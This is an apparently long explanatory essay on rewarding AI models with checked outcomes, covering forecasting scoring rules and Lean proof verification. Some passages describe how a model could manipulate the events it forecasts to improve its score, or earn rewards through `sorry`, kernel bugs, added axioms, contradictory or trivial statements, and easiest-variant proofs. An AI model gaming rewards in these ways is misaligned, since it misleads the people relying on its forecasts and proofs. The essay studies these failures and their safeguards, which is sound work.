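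Other scoring rules don't avoid the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the only honest forecast isn't the best-scoring one. Under fairly mild assumptions, the two almost never coincide. For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed rule can keep the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, but it penalizes errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so a model might learn to forecast well only where the penalties are large. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast will be close to honest. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but only for yes-or-no questions and particular kinds of influence.

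There can also be several honest forecasts. In the bank example that Oesterheld and colleagues use, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% for a run would each be exactly right, with expected Brier scores of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. In the same example, forecasting a run with certainty would make its chance 94.6% and give an expected score of 0.054. A model that only minimized its expected score would therefore choose the forecast most likely to ruin the bank.

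Whether training teaches a model to manipulate the events it forecasts depends on the method. Training on events that have already happened doesn't reward manipulation, because the model's forecasts can't influence them. The danger arises when training rewards a model for published forecasts that helped bring about the outcomes they predicted.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that training can still lead to honest forecasts if each update treats the outcome as fixed. In the 0.3 + 0.5p example, publishing a forecast of 1 makes the true chance 0.8. Training then moves the forecast to 0.8, which makes the chance 0.7, and further updates move both toward 0.6. GRPO should work similarly if developers publish only one forecast from each group, because it scores the whole group against the same outcome. But in the bank example, this process leads to 10% if the first forecast is below 60%, and to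 90% if it is above. The final forecast is honest either way, but the arbitrary starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

For some questions, every possible forecast is wrong because the outcome depends on the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. If the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, the government orders social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise, the government does nothing and there are many cases.

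One suggestion is to make two conditional forecasts instead, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. Both remain correct after publication. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures under different levels of pollution.

The forecasts can still influence which condition comes true. Suppose a government will choose whichever of two policies has the higher forecast chance of success. Policy A would succeed 50% of the time and policy B 10%. If the model forecasts these chances accurately, the government chooses A and the model's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the model instead forecasts 0% for A and 10% for B, the government chooses B and the expected score improves to 0.09. The false forecast for A is never scored because the government never tries A.

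One proposed solution is for the government to occasionally choose a policy at random and give more weight to scores for policies that it rarely chooses. Every policy then has some chance of being tried, so the model can no longer make a false forecast without risking a lower score. However, the government must sometimes adopt the policy that it expects to be worse.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

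Armstrong and O'Rourke worried that a very capable AI might use its answers to manipulate people, and they proposed another solution, intended to remove any reward for doing so.

One system hides a small, random share of the model's forecasts from everyone. An automated program scores each hidden forecast with a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known. The other forecasts earn a reward of 0 whatever happens, and people read them only after the model has been shut down. The model doesn't know which forecasts will be hidden, so it does best by always answering as if nobody will read the answer.

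The answer is then an honest forecast of what would happen if the forecast were not published. In the earlier example, suppose the event has a 40% chance without a published forecast. The model learns to answer 40%, but publishing that answer raises the true chance to 50%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast if people did. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 when the network published a forecast of 6. To be right after publication, the network would have had to predict 10.5.

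This mismatch can be useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prevent the predicted harm. A health agency needs a forecast of how many people will catch a disease if nobody hears the warning, even though publishing that forecast should make it wrong.

With this method, a system that hides 1% of its forecasts learns nothing from the other 99%. The method also requires secrecy. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second model the same question, the first model may predict a world influenced by the second model's answer. Many companies now sell forecasts, so it would be hard to hide every forecast about an important event.

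### Vague questions

An outcome can also fail as a label because people disagree about whether it occurred. In January 2026, US special forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that killed 75 people. Polymarket users had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela that year. According to Quartz, the contract required a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela." President Trump had said that the United States would "run" the country. Polymarket ruled that neither the raid nor this statement was enough, and the price of a "yes" bet fell below 5%. Some users accused Polymarket of changing the meaning of the bet.

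The dispute was over the meaning of "invasion" and the government's intentions, not whether the raid had taken place. Under Polymarket's ruling, a model that predicted the raid and gave an invasion a 90% chance would have a Brier score of 0.81, while a model that predicted nothing would happen and answered 2% would have a better score of 0.0004.

A Polymarket ruling is still a judgment, even though a model can't sway it with reasoning that Polymarket never sees. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes how some contracts are decided by anonymous cryptocurrency holders who argue in an online chatroom. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports on a $242 million market about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit. The market first resolved yes, then changed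 to no after nine days of disputes about his clothes. That change would have moved the Brier score of a 90% forecast of yes from 0.01 to 0.81.

More careful wording prevents some disputes, but it takes a lot of work and can miss the point of the question. Sempere reports that a colleague knows of at least five definitions of human-level AI. He prefers to ask several precise, overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index. A model would then get a clear label for each question, though someone would still have to decide how well the index represents the original idea. Precise wording can't help when no possible event would settle the question.

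How even a well-worded question resolves depends on whoever reports the facts. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside a Jerusalem suburb. Polymarket users had bet on whether an Iranian missile would strike Israel that day, and Fabian's report became evidence in a dispute over the outcome. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes messages giving Fabian 90 minutes to "update the lie," and Fabian, in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, recounts death threats from people who wanted the story rewritten. If Fabian had given in, the market might have recorded the wrong outcome, and a model trained on that outcome would have been penalized for an accurate forecast.

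## How a checked proof becomes a reward

A forecasting question may take years to resolve, and the result can depend on how a platform interprets the word "invasion". A proof assistant can accept or reject a formal proof within seconds of a model writing it, and nobody has to interpret the evidence. But someone has to supply statements for the model to prove, and the model has to prove some of them before it can learn anything.

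### A theorem in three lines

This is a complete theorem and proof in Lean:

```lean
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) (f : A → B) (g : B → C) : A → C := by
  intro a
  exact g (f a)
```

The theorem is that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. For example, if rain makes the street wet and a wet street is slippery, then rain makes the street slippery.

The top line states a theorem named `chain`. `(A B C : Prop)` introduces three propositions, which could be any claims. `(f : A → B)` assumes a proof, named f, that A implies B, and `(g : B → C)` assumes a proof, named g, that B implies C. The claim to be proved, `A → C`, comes after the last single colon, and `by` marks the start of the proof.

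The other two lines are tactics, which are commands that change the goal, Lean's term for what remains to be proved. At the start, the goal is A → C. The tactic `intro a` assumes that A is true and names its proof a, which leaves the goal C. The tactic `exact g (f a)` then supplies a proof of C. Applying f to a gives a proof of B, and applying g to that gives a proof of C. No goals remain, so the proof is finished.

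### Why a small kernel is enough

Kim and Yun explain in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) that Lean first works through the tactics, finds the earlier theorems they refer to and records the goals they leave. This produces a single expression, which the kernel must check before Lean accepts the proof. For the theorem above, the expression is `fun a => g (f a)`, a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of C.

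The kernel works out what the expression proves and compares this with the statement. f takes a proof of A, and a is one, so `f a` is a proof of B. g takes a proof of B, so `g (f a)` is a proof of C. The whole expression proves A → C, which matches the statement. If a model had written `exact g a` instead, Lean would have rejected it, because g takes a proof of B and a is a proof of A. The expression for a research-level theorem can be enormous, but the kernel checks it in many steps like these.

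Most of Lean's code lies outside the kernel, including tactics that run long automatic searches and could contain bugs. A bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. The kernel also checks any proof by a language model, even one that writes nonsense most of the time. A mathematician therefore has to trust the kernel's rules and the code that applies them, but not the proof's author. The kernel is small enough for specialists to read in full, and programmers have written separate checkers for Lean proofs, so a mistake in one program would have to recur in another to go unnoticed.

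A proof that no person has read can still be convincing, because the kernel applies the same rules to every step. A human referee may tire late in a long proof or skip a step that looks routine. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions to know what the kernel has confirmed.

### A label without luck

A proof needs only one check, because the kernel gives the same verdict every time it checks the same file. A valid proof therefore never scores lower than an invalid one through bad luck. When two forecasters are compared, luck can hide which one is better even after hundreds of questions.

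Time limits on checking create a small exception. Kim and Yun gave Lean 15 seconds per proof, so a valid proof that took longer to check would have earned nothing. A time limit never causes a false proof to be rewarded.

A rejection also gives much less information than an acceptance, because the theorem may still be true, as it is for the failed attempt ending in `exact g a`. The reward applies only to the attempt, and a statement that the model can neither prove nor disprove has no label, however likely it seems to be true.

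### The training loop

He, Fried and Welleck give a clear example of the full procedure in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025). They started with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already write Lean proofs of moderate difficulty, and trained it on 9,600 statements, each written in both ordinary language and Lean. The model wrote 32 attempted proofs of each statement, and each attempt earned 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. GRPO then made the accepted proofs more likely. One pass through the statements required 307,200 checks, too many for mathematicians to do by hand.

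Suppose one of the 32 proofs is valid. The group's mean reward is then 1/32, or about 0.03. He et al. used the version of GRPO that divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which is 0.174 here, so the valid proof gets an advantage of 5.6 and each failed one gets −0.18. The division does no harm in this case, unlike with forecasts.

The program that assigns the reward has to check more than whether Lean reported an error. Lean's users can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will then accept the file with a warning. This lets mathematicians fill in a step later, but in training it would teach the model to answer every question with `sorry`. The program therefore has to score any proof that contains `sorry` as 0.

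### Where the statements come from

The loop needs only a statement to prove, without example proofs or an answer key, because Lean can check a proof that nobody has seen before. But the statement has to be in Lean, and most mathematics is written in ordinary language. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems and invites people to set their AI agents to work on them. By its own count, only 1,939 of the problems, or about 3%, have a statement in Lean.

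The usual remedy is automatic formalization, in which a language model translates ordinary mathematical problems into formal statements. Most of the statements used by He and colleagues came from Lean Workbook, a collection of about 140,000 that other researchers had produced this way. Google DeepMind used the same approach on a much larger scale for AlphaProof, its system for proving theorems in Lean. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the company fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the later article on AlphaProof in *Nature*, reports 80 million formal statements, which would be about 80 per original problem.

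Translation errors matter less when training a model, though they would be serious for someone who wanted the original problem solved. If the translator writes "greater than" where the problem had "at least", the new statement is still precise mathematics, and the model can still learn from a valid proof of it.

Some errors do make a statement useless for training. If the translator drops an assumption, the statement may become false, and then no proof of it can earn a reward. AlphaProof could still use many of these statements because it tried to disprove each one as well as prove it. Lean checks a disproof in the same way, as a proof that the statement is false. A translator may also write assumptions that contradict each other, such as x > 2 and x < 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the model would earn a reward for finding the contradiction rather than for doing the intended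 mathematics.

### When every attempt fails

The model learns nothing from a group of proofs that all get the same reward, and on hard problems all 32 proofs often fail. The model is therefore least likely to learn from the problems that could teach it the most. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, all 32 fail only 3% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they all fail 72% of the time, and if it is 0.1%, 97% of the time.

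He and colleagues dealt with this partly by choosing easier statements. From the 140,000 statements in Lean Workbook, they took about 10,000 that an earlier project had proved through a search that took a great deal of computation. They also set aside groups in which every proof had the same reward, and updated the model only once they had collected enough groups with differing rewards. These choices avoid wasted updates but limit training to statements that another system has already proved.

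Another approach, described in slides from Harvard's CS 2824 course, is to split a proof into smaller parts. A general reasoning model writes the outline in Lean and puts `sorry` wherever a step is missing, then a specialized prover with 7 billion parameters tries to fill each gap. If the prover had a 50% chance at each step of a ten-step proof, it would complete the whole proof in about one of a thousand attempts, but it would need only two attempts on average to fill each gap separately. The slides show a proof of about 280 lines for a problem from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad.

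This works only if the steps missing from the outline are true. Lean can confirm that those steps would together prove the theorem, but if one of them is false, the prover will never be able to prove that step.

### AlphaProof and easier versions of a problem

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning method that earlier taught a program to play chess and Go. It searches through possible proof steps rather than writing whole proofs, and Lean works out the consequences of each step. When the search finds a complete proof or disproof, training makes the language model more likely to produce the steps in it. The improved model can then prove harder statements, and those proofs are used in the next round of training. Google DeepMind ran this loop for weeks on millions of problems before the 2024 Olympiad.

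Google DeepMind also continued training AlphaProof during the contest. The system generated variations of each problem, tried to prove them, and learned from the proofs it found until it could solve the original. It might first try a statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit, according to examples that Google DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave in a podcast and Rute (2024) relayed on a forum for Lean users.

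One of the problems that year asked for every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers. A variant of the kind Kohli described might assume that α is rational, or that it lies between −10 and 10. Suppose the model has practically no chance of proving the full result but proves the rational case once in fifty attempts. The variant then gives it a successful proof to train on. That training makes the model more likely to use the same methods, some of which may also work for the full problem.

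AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they earned 28 of the 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

The result wasn't directly comparable to a student's, because people had translated the problems into Lean by hand and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. But it was strong evidence that training on checked proofs works. Lean had accepted every proof that AlphaProof learned from, and two prominent mathematicians gave its contest solutions full marks. It is harder to tell how much of the success came from the training before the contest, the training on variants or the search, because the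 result combines all three.

### New proofs or more reliable ones

A model that proves more theorems after training may have learned to find new proofs, or it may have become more reliable at finding proofs it already found occasionally. The difference matters in mathematics because a computer can make thousands of attempts and needs only one to succeed.

He and colleagues separated these possibilities by varying the number of attempts. If a model has a chance p of proving a theorem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is

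1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose training raises p, the chance that a single attempt proves a theorem, by a fifth. If p was 1/2, it rises from 50% to 60%, but the chance of success over 512 attempts was already almost 100%. If p was 1/512, it barely changes, but the chance over 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%. Training therefore has to make rare proofs more likely for the model to prove more theorems with many attempts.

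On 200 theorems kept for testing, a model trained with ordinary GRPO did much better than the original when each model had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse when each had several hundred. When He and colleagues compared the model's probability of producing particular proofs before and after training, they found that GRPO usually raised it for valid proofs that were already common, but almost never for the rarest ones. Nothing in GRPO's formula requires this, and they attribute it to the optimization procedure that carries out the updates.

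To address this, the researchers gave larger rewards to unusual valid proofs. They ranked the 32 proofs of each statement by how likely the model had been to write them. If the most likely proof was valid, it received 0.75 instead of 1, and the reward for a valid proof rose with its rank to about 0.99 for the least likely. Invalid proofs still received 0, however unusual they were. The researchers also tried making several updates with each batch of proofs. GRPO limits how far the updates from one batch can raise a proof's probability. Once the common proofs reach that limit, further updates can raise the probability of only the rare ones.

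The table shows how many of the 9,600 training statements each version proved with 32 attempts. Each model saw a statement only once, so it could not have learned the proof beforehand.

| Method | Statements proved |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO with two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO with higher rewards for unusual proofs | 8,023 |
| Both changes | 8,065 |

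With both changes, the model proved 358 more statements than the untrained one, more than twice the gain from ordinary GRPO. It also did better on the test theorems across a wide range of N. The three modified versions also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, but the researchers found that this penalty alone helped little.

Even with a perfect checker, training may not extend what a model can prove, and whether it does can depend on the details of the algorithm. The experiment was too limited to show how far the improved method would go. It used a small model, proofs of at most 512 tokens and a single pass through the data, and an earlier system had already proved nearly all the statements. AlphaProof's repeated rounds of training on increasingly hard problems are better suited to finding proofs that the original model would never have written.

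### Credit for verified steps

A failed proof of 20 steps may contain 15 good ones, but a reward of 0 scores them the same as the bad ones. Lean reports which tactic caused an error, and Kim and Yun used these reports to give partial credit.

If the whole proof is valid, every tactic in it earns 1. If the proof fails, the tactics before the first error earn one fixed amount and all the later ones earn another. Lean might accept some of the tactics after the error when it considers them separately, but the model wrote them on the basis of a step that didn't work, so Kim and Yun count them as wrong. The advantage of a tactic is

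tactic advantage = tactic reward − share of the group's proofs that are valid

They add this to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token.

Suppose a failed attempt at the theorem `chain` consists of `intro a` and then `exact g a`. Suppose also, for illustration, that tactics before the first error earn 0.5 and the rest earn 0. If every proof in the group fails, the ordinary advantages are all 0, but `intro a` now gets +0.5, so the model becomes more likely to begin that way. If three-quarters of the group's proofs are valid, `intro a` gets −0.25 in the failed attempt. This penalty makes some sense on an easy problem, where the model should be finishing its proofs.

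The partial credit is still a ground-truth signal, because no wording can make Lean accept an invalid step. But a valid step isn't necessarily useful. The tactic `exfalso` replaces any goal with the goal of proving a contradiction, which Lean always allows because anything follows from a contradiction. In the proof of `chain`, though, the assumptions don't contradict each other, so the proof can't be completed after this step. Under Kim and Yun's rule, `exfalso` would earn as much as `intro a` in a failed proof. A model could in principle collect partial credit by starting with valid steps that don't help prove the theorem, so tactics in complete proofs need to earn clearly more.

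The method helped a little. Kim and Yun trained two models with 7 billion parameters each and tested them on MiniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, and ProofNet, which draws on university textbooks. They tested each model with limits of 32 and 64 attempts per problem. Seven of the eight scores rose, by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, and the other fell by 0.1 points. The largest gain was on MiniF2F, from 56.7% to 59.2%, or about six more problems out of 244.

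These figures compare the models before and after training, so some of the gain may have come from the ordinary reward for complete proofs. Kim and Yun also trained models on that reward alone, and report that partial credit did better in most settings. More search can matter more than either reward. An older DeepSeek prover using step-by-step search with a budget of 3,200 scored 21.5% on ProofNet, while neither of Kim and Yun's models reached 20%.

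### AI proof in December 2026

AI systems have since moved from competition problems to some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and no earlier year had more than four. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

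*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from the AI evaluator METR, called the rate at which mathematicians solve problems from well-known lists a "crude metric", and concluded in August only that an acceleration was likely. A frequently mentioned problem isn't necessarily deep, and a count gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as the hundredth problem on a list. Still, a jump from at most four solved problems in a year to 32 in six months is too large for the choice of list to explain.

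djbinder's figures suggest that AI has not mainly been finding counterexamples, which can require more searching than insight. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share (78 of 372 results) in a collection that OpenAI released in October.

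There is limited evidence that these successes came from training on checked proofs. Many of the results came from general-purpose models that worked in ordinary mathematical language, and Lean was used only later, if at all. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of one such project. An internal version of the company's Astra model found the arguments for all ten problems for a total of about $2,000 in tokens. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and afterward it translated the work into formal proofs.

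Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results in the October collection came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." The model evidently found many of its arguments without using Lean.

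Lean may still have played a role in the training. A model that can translate its own research into formal proofs has learned a lot of Lean somewhere, and OpenAI may well have rewarded it for proofs that the kernel accepted. But a formal proof produced afterward is evidence that the result is correct, and it reveals little about how the model learned to find it. By contrast, AlphaProof's developers, He and colleagues, and Kim and Yun trained their models directly on whether Lean accepted a proof. AlphaProof Nexus, a successor to AlphaProof, has also used Lean proofs to settle nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

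The newest major result shows how an informal argument and a formal proof of the same claim can differ. In six papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture concerns spaces whose points can be matched one to one with those of the four-dimensional sphere by a continuous map with a continuous inverse. It says that any such space can also be matched to the sphere smoothly, with no kinks in either direction. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference between continuous and smooth matching with the function y = x³. The function is smooth and its inverse, the cube root, is continuous, but the graph of the cube root is vertical at zero, so the inverse isn't smooth there.

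To disprove the conjecture, OpenAI's model had to find an exotic sphere, a space that matches the sphere continuously but not smoothly, and prove that no smooth match exists. Showing that one map isn't smooth both ways is not enough, since another map between the same two spaces might be. Mathematicians instead use an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly. If the invariant differs, the spaces have no smooth match.

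The lead paper uses an invariant based on Khovanov homology, a theory that grew out of the study of knots. The Lean proof instead distinguishes one exotic sphere from the ordinary one by counting solutions to equations from physics that describe monopoles. One exotic sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture, and the formal theorem is only that the conjecture is false. GeekRadar reports that a public run of Lean accepted the proof, which relies only on Lean's standard axioms and leaves no steps unproved. The papers' further results, including that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, are not part of the formal theorem, and specialists have only begun to examine them.

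Kim Morrison, who helped develop the mathematics behind the Khovanov argument, was delighted by the result in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), but regretted that this half of it had no Lean proof, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has published a plan for formalizing the argument and the first pieces of Lean code, and has invited others to use their AIs to formalize the rest.

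## What a checked proof leaves unchecked

When Lean accepts a proof, it confirms that the conclusion follows from the stated premises. Anyone who relies on the result must also trust the checker, understand what the formal statement means and accept the premises.

### Bugs in the checker

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The proof had no gaps marked with `sorry`, and Lean accepted it, but it was wrong. Lean's chief architect reported in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the kernel had failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name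 for a proposition that can't be true. A kernel that accepts such a proof can be made to accept a proof of anything. The developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

Kumar's file had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but that version had a different one that let the proof through. A third checker, lean4lean, has a partial proof of its own correctness, but it had the same bug as the kernel, in a part that the correctness proof didn't cover.

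In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubted that second checkers are worth the trouble, and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used AI to find several more kernel bugs, and that nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. But Lean's release notes describe another bogus proof that nanoda accepted. A second checker therefore reduces the chance that a false proof will pass, but doesn't eliminate it.

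Mathematicians rarely run into such bugs by accident, but the bugs are a greater risk in training. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one tactic report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had properly checked. At least three of the proofs claimed for the language model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. If a model produced such a proof during training, GRPO would reinforce it as if it were valid.

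A proof can also pass because of an added axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add one, even the theorem they want to prove. The usual safeguard is to have Lean list the axioms each proof depends on, and to reject the proof if any aren't on a short approved list. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) applied this check to every accepted proof by three language models, and reports that for two of them no proof depended on a hidden `sorry`.

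The list of axioms must come from somewhere that the submitted file can't alter. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), a project on flight control, the original audit read the axioms from a log that the file could write to, and it accepted a proof of `False`. The developers now get the axioms directly from Lean. They also regularly submit a proof with a fake axiom to make sure the audit rejects it.

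A second, simplified checker could speed up the many checks that training requires, but a bug in it could label false training examples as proved. Peano Lab's *Training a Peano policy without trusting it* (2026) gives this reason for not using one in a project that trains a small model to prove theorems of arithmetic. The developers instead saved time by removing the web page and display from their prover, and kept the final kernel check.

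*AXLE* (2026) describes a cloud service for checking Lean proofs and acknowledges that the service's standard check can accept a proof of `False` that has bypassed the kernel. A stricter tool catches this by rechecking everything with the kernel from a clean start. *AXLE* recommends adding a strict checker for proofs from untrusted sources. A model in training should count as an untrusted source, even without any intent to cheat.

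Lean's safeguards have improved since the Collatz episode. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced a command that rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of these four, con-leche, and proved it consistent. Another is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, which guards against faults in Lean's compiler. Con-leche checks Mathlib, a mathematical library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds, so strict checking doesn't have to be slow.

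Con-leche's proof of consistency assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains how much a proof depends on such assumptions. Suppose Lean proves that a program never breaks a certain rule. If this were false, the program would break the rule in some particular run, and Lean could verify that run step by step, so Lean's theory would contradict itself. A theorem of this kind is therefore true if the theory is consistent. Other theorems need the stronger assumption that the theory doesn't prove falsehoods. Few mathematicians doubt either assumption, and mistakes in the theorem's statement are a much more common problem.

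### A proof of the wrong statement

In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a negative result. If the answer would be below zero, Lean gives 0, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used this to write a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A simplified version looks like this:

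```lean
theorem looks_like_goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p + q) - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

The statement in the second line is that there are primes p and q for which (p + q) − n = 0. In ordinary mathematics this would mean that p + q = n, but in Lean it means only that p + q is no greater than n. The proof in the last line can therefore use p = q = 3 for every n, including 20.

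Karazoupis's version passed six kernel checks. Of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested, 3 + 3 equals only 6. The kernels all worked correctly, and adding more wouldn't help, because they would all check the same statement.

People also make such mistakes by accident. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public collection of formal statements of seven famous problems, and its maintainers had to correct or withdraw parts of at least five in 2026. One is whether P equals NP, where P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly and NP those whose solutions it can check quickly. An encoding error put every problem in NP, including problems that no program can solve. With that definition, it would be easy to prove that P and NP differ, but the proof would have no bearing on the real question.

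The Hodge conjecture makes a claim about certain geometric spaces. In the collection's version, the definitions wrongly implied that none of these spaces had any points, which made the claim trivially true.

Automatic translation produces many errors too. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained to translate problems into Lean. On one benchmark, an automatic test confirmed that the model's first attempt was equivalent to a reference translation only 40.5% of the time. The true error rate was probably below 59.5%, because the test can miss correct translations. But reference translations also contain errors. *ReForm* (2025) reports that experts reviewing 859 problems from two standard benchmarks found errors in meaning in up to 38.5% of the human-written translations. Newer models probably do better, but errors remain. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) describes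 an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks that found 4,833 faults that had passed Lean's checks, including false statements and theorems that were true for trivial reasons.

Simple tests catch some of these mistakes. Trying n = 20 exposes the false Goldbach statement. Anyone who changes a statement in the Millennium collection is now asked to include a test showing that it isn't trivially provable or refutable. *ProofVMM* (2026) summarizes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's stricter standard for proofs of major results. The formal statement must match a trusted version, the proof must establish exactly that statement, and an independent kernel must accept the proof.

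Someone still has to decide whether the trusted version is right, but this is usually much less work than reading the proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is more than 13 million lines long, while the theorem's statement takes about one line and uses only whole numbers and powers. The statement of the Hodge conjecture is harder to check because it depends on many advanced definitions, some of which Mathlib doesn't have yet.

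### Two answers to the Navier–Stokes problem

A formal statement can also be faithful to the official question without being the question that people most wanted to answer. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official description, Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

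- **A:** With no outside force, every smooth starting motion in infinite space has a smooth solution for all time.
- **B:** The same is true for motion that repeats periodically in space.
- **C:** In infinite space, there is a smooth starting motion and a smooth outside force for which no such solution exists.
- **D:** The same is true for the periodic case.

A and C could both be true, because C lets the mathematician choose the outside force. This would be the case if a fluid can develop a singularity only when something pushes it. If a fluid can develop one with no outside force, A is false and C is still true, since C allows a force of zero.

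On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of C and D, in which a smooth force drives a fluid from rest to a singularity. On November 20, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof in which a singularity develops with no outside force. Tao notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that this proof also has a Lean version.

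The September proof solved the problem as officially worded. Fefferman had offered four options to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem", and told Quanta Magazine, "I was thrilled that the problem was solved." But *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many mathematicians consider the version without a force to be the real problem. OpenAI stressed that the force in its proof stays smooth and that the breakdown comes from the motion of the fluid itself. The proof therefore doesn't rely on an infinite force, but only the November proof shows whether a fluid can break down with nothing pushing it. Lean can confirm both theorems, but people have to decide which one answers their question.

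The wording also matters when an AI system looks for a solution, because a system that can succeed by proving any of several statements will tend to prove the easiest. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others.

Asking only for a proof that at least one of the four statements holds would even make the problem trivial, because A and C can't both be false. If A is false, some smooth starting motion has no smooth solution under a force of zero, which is an example of C. (Rescaling the equations extends this to fluids of any viscosity.) The maintainers of the Millennium collection twice had to remove a version of the problem stated this way.

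### The paper and the Lean file

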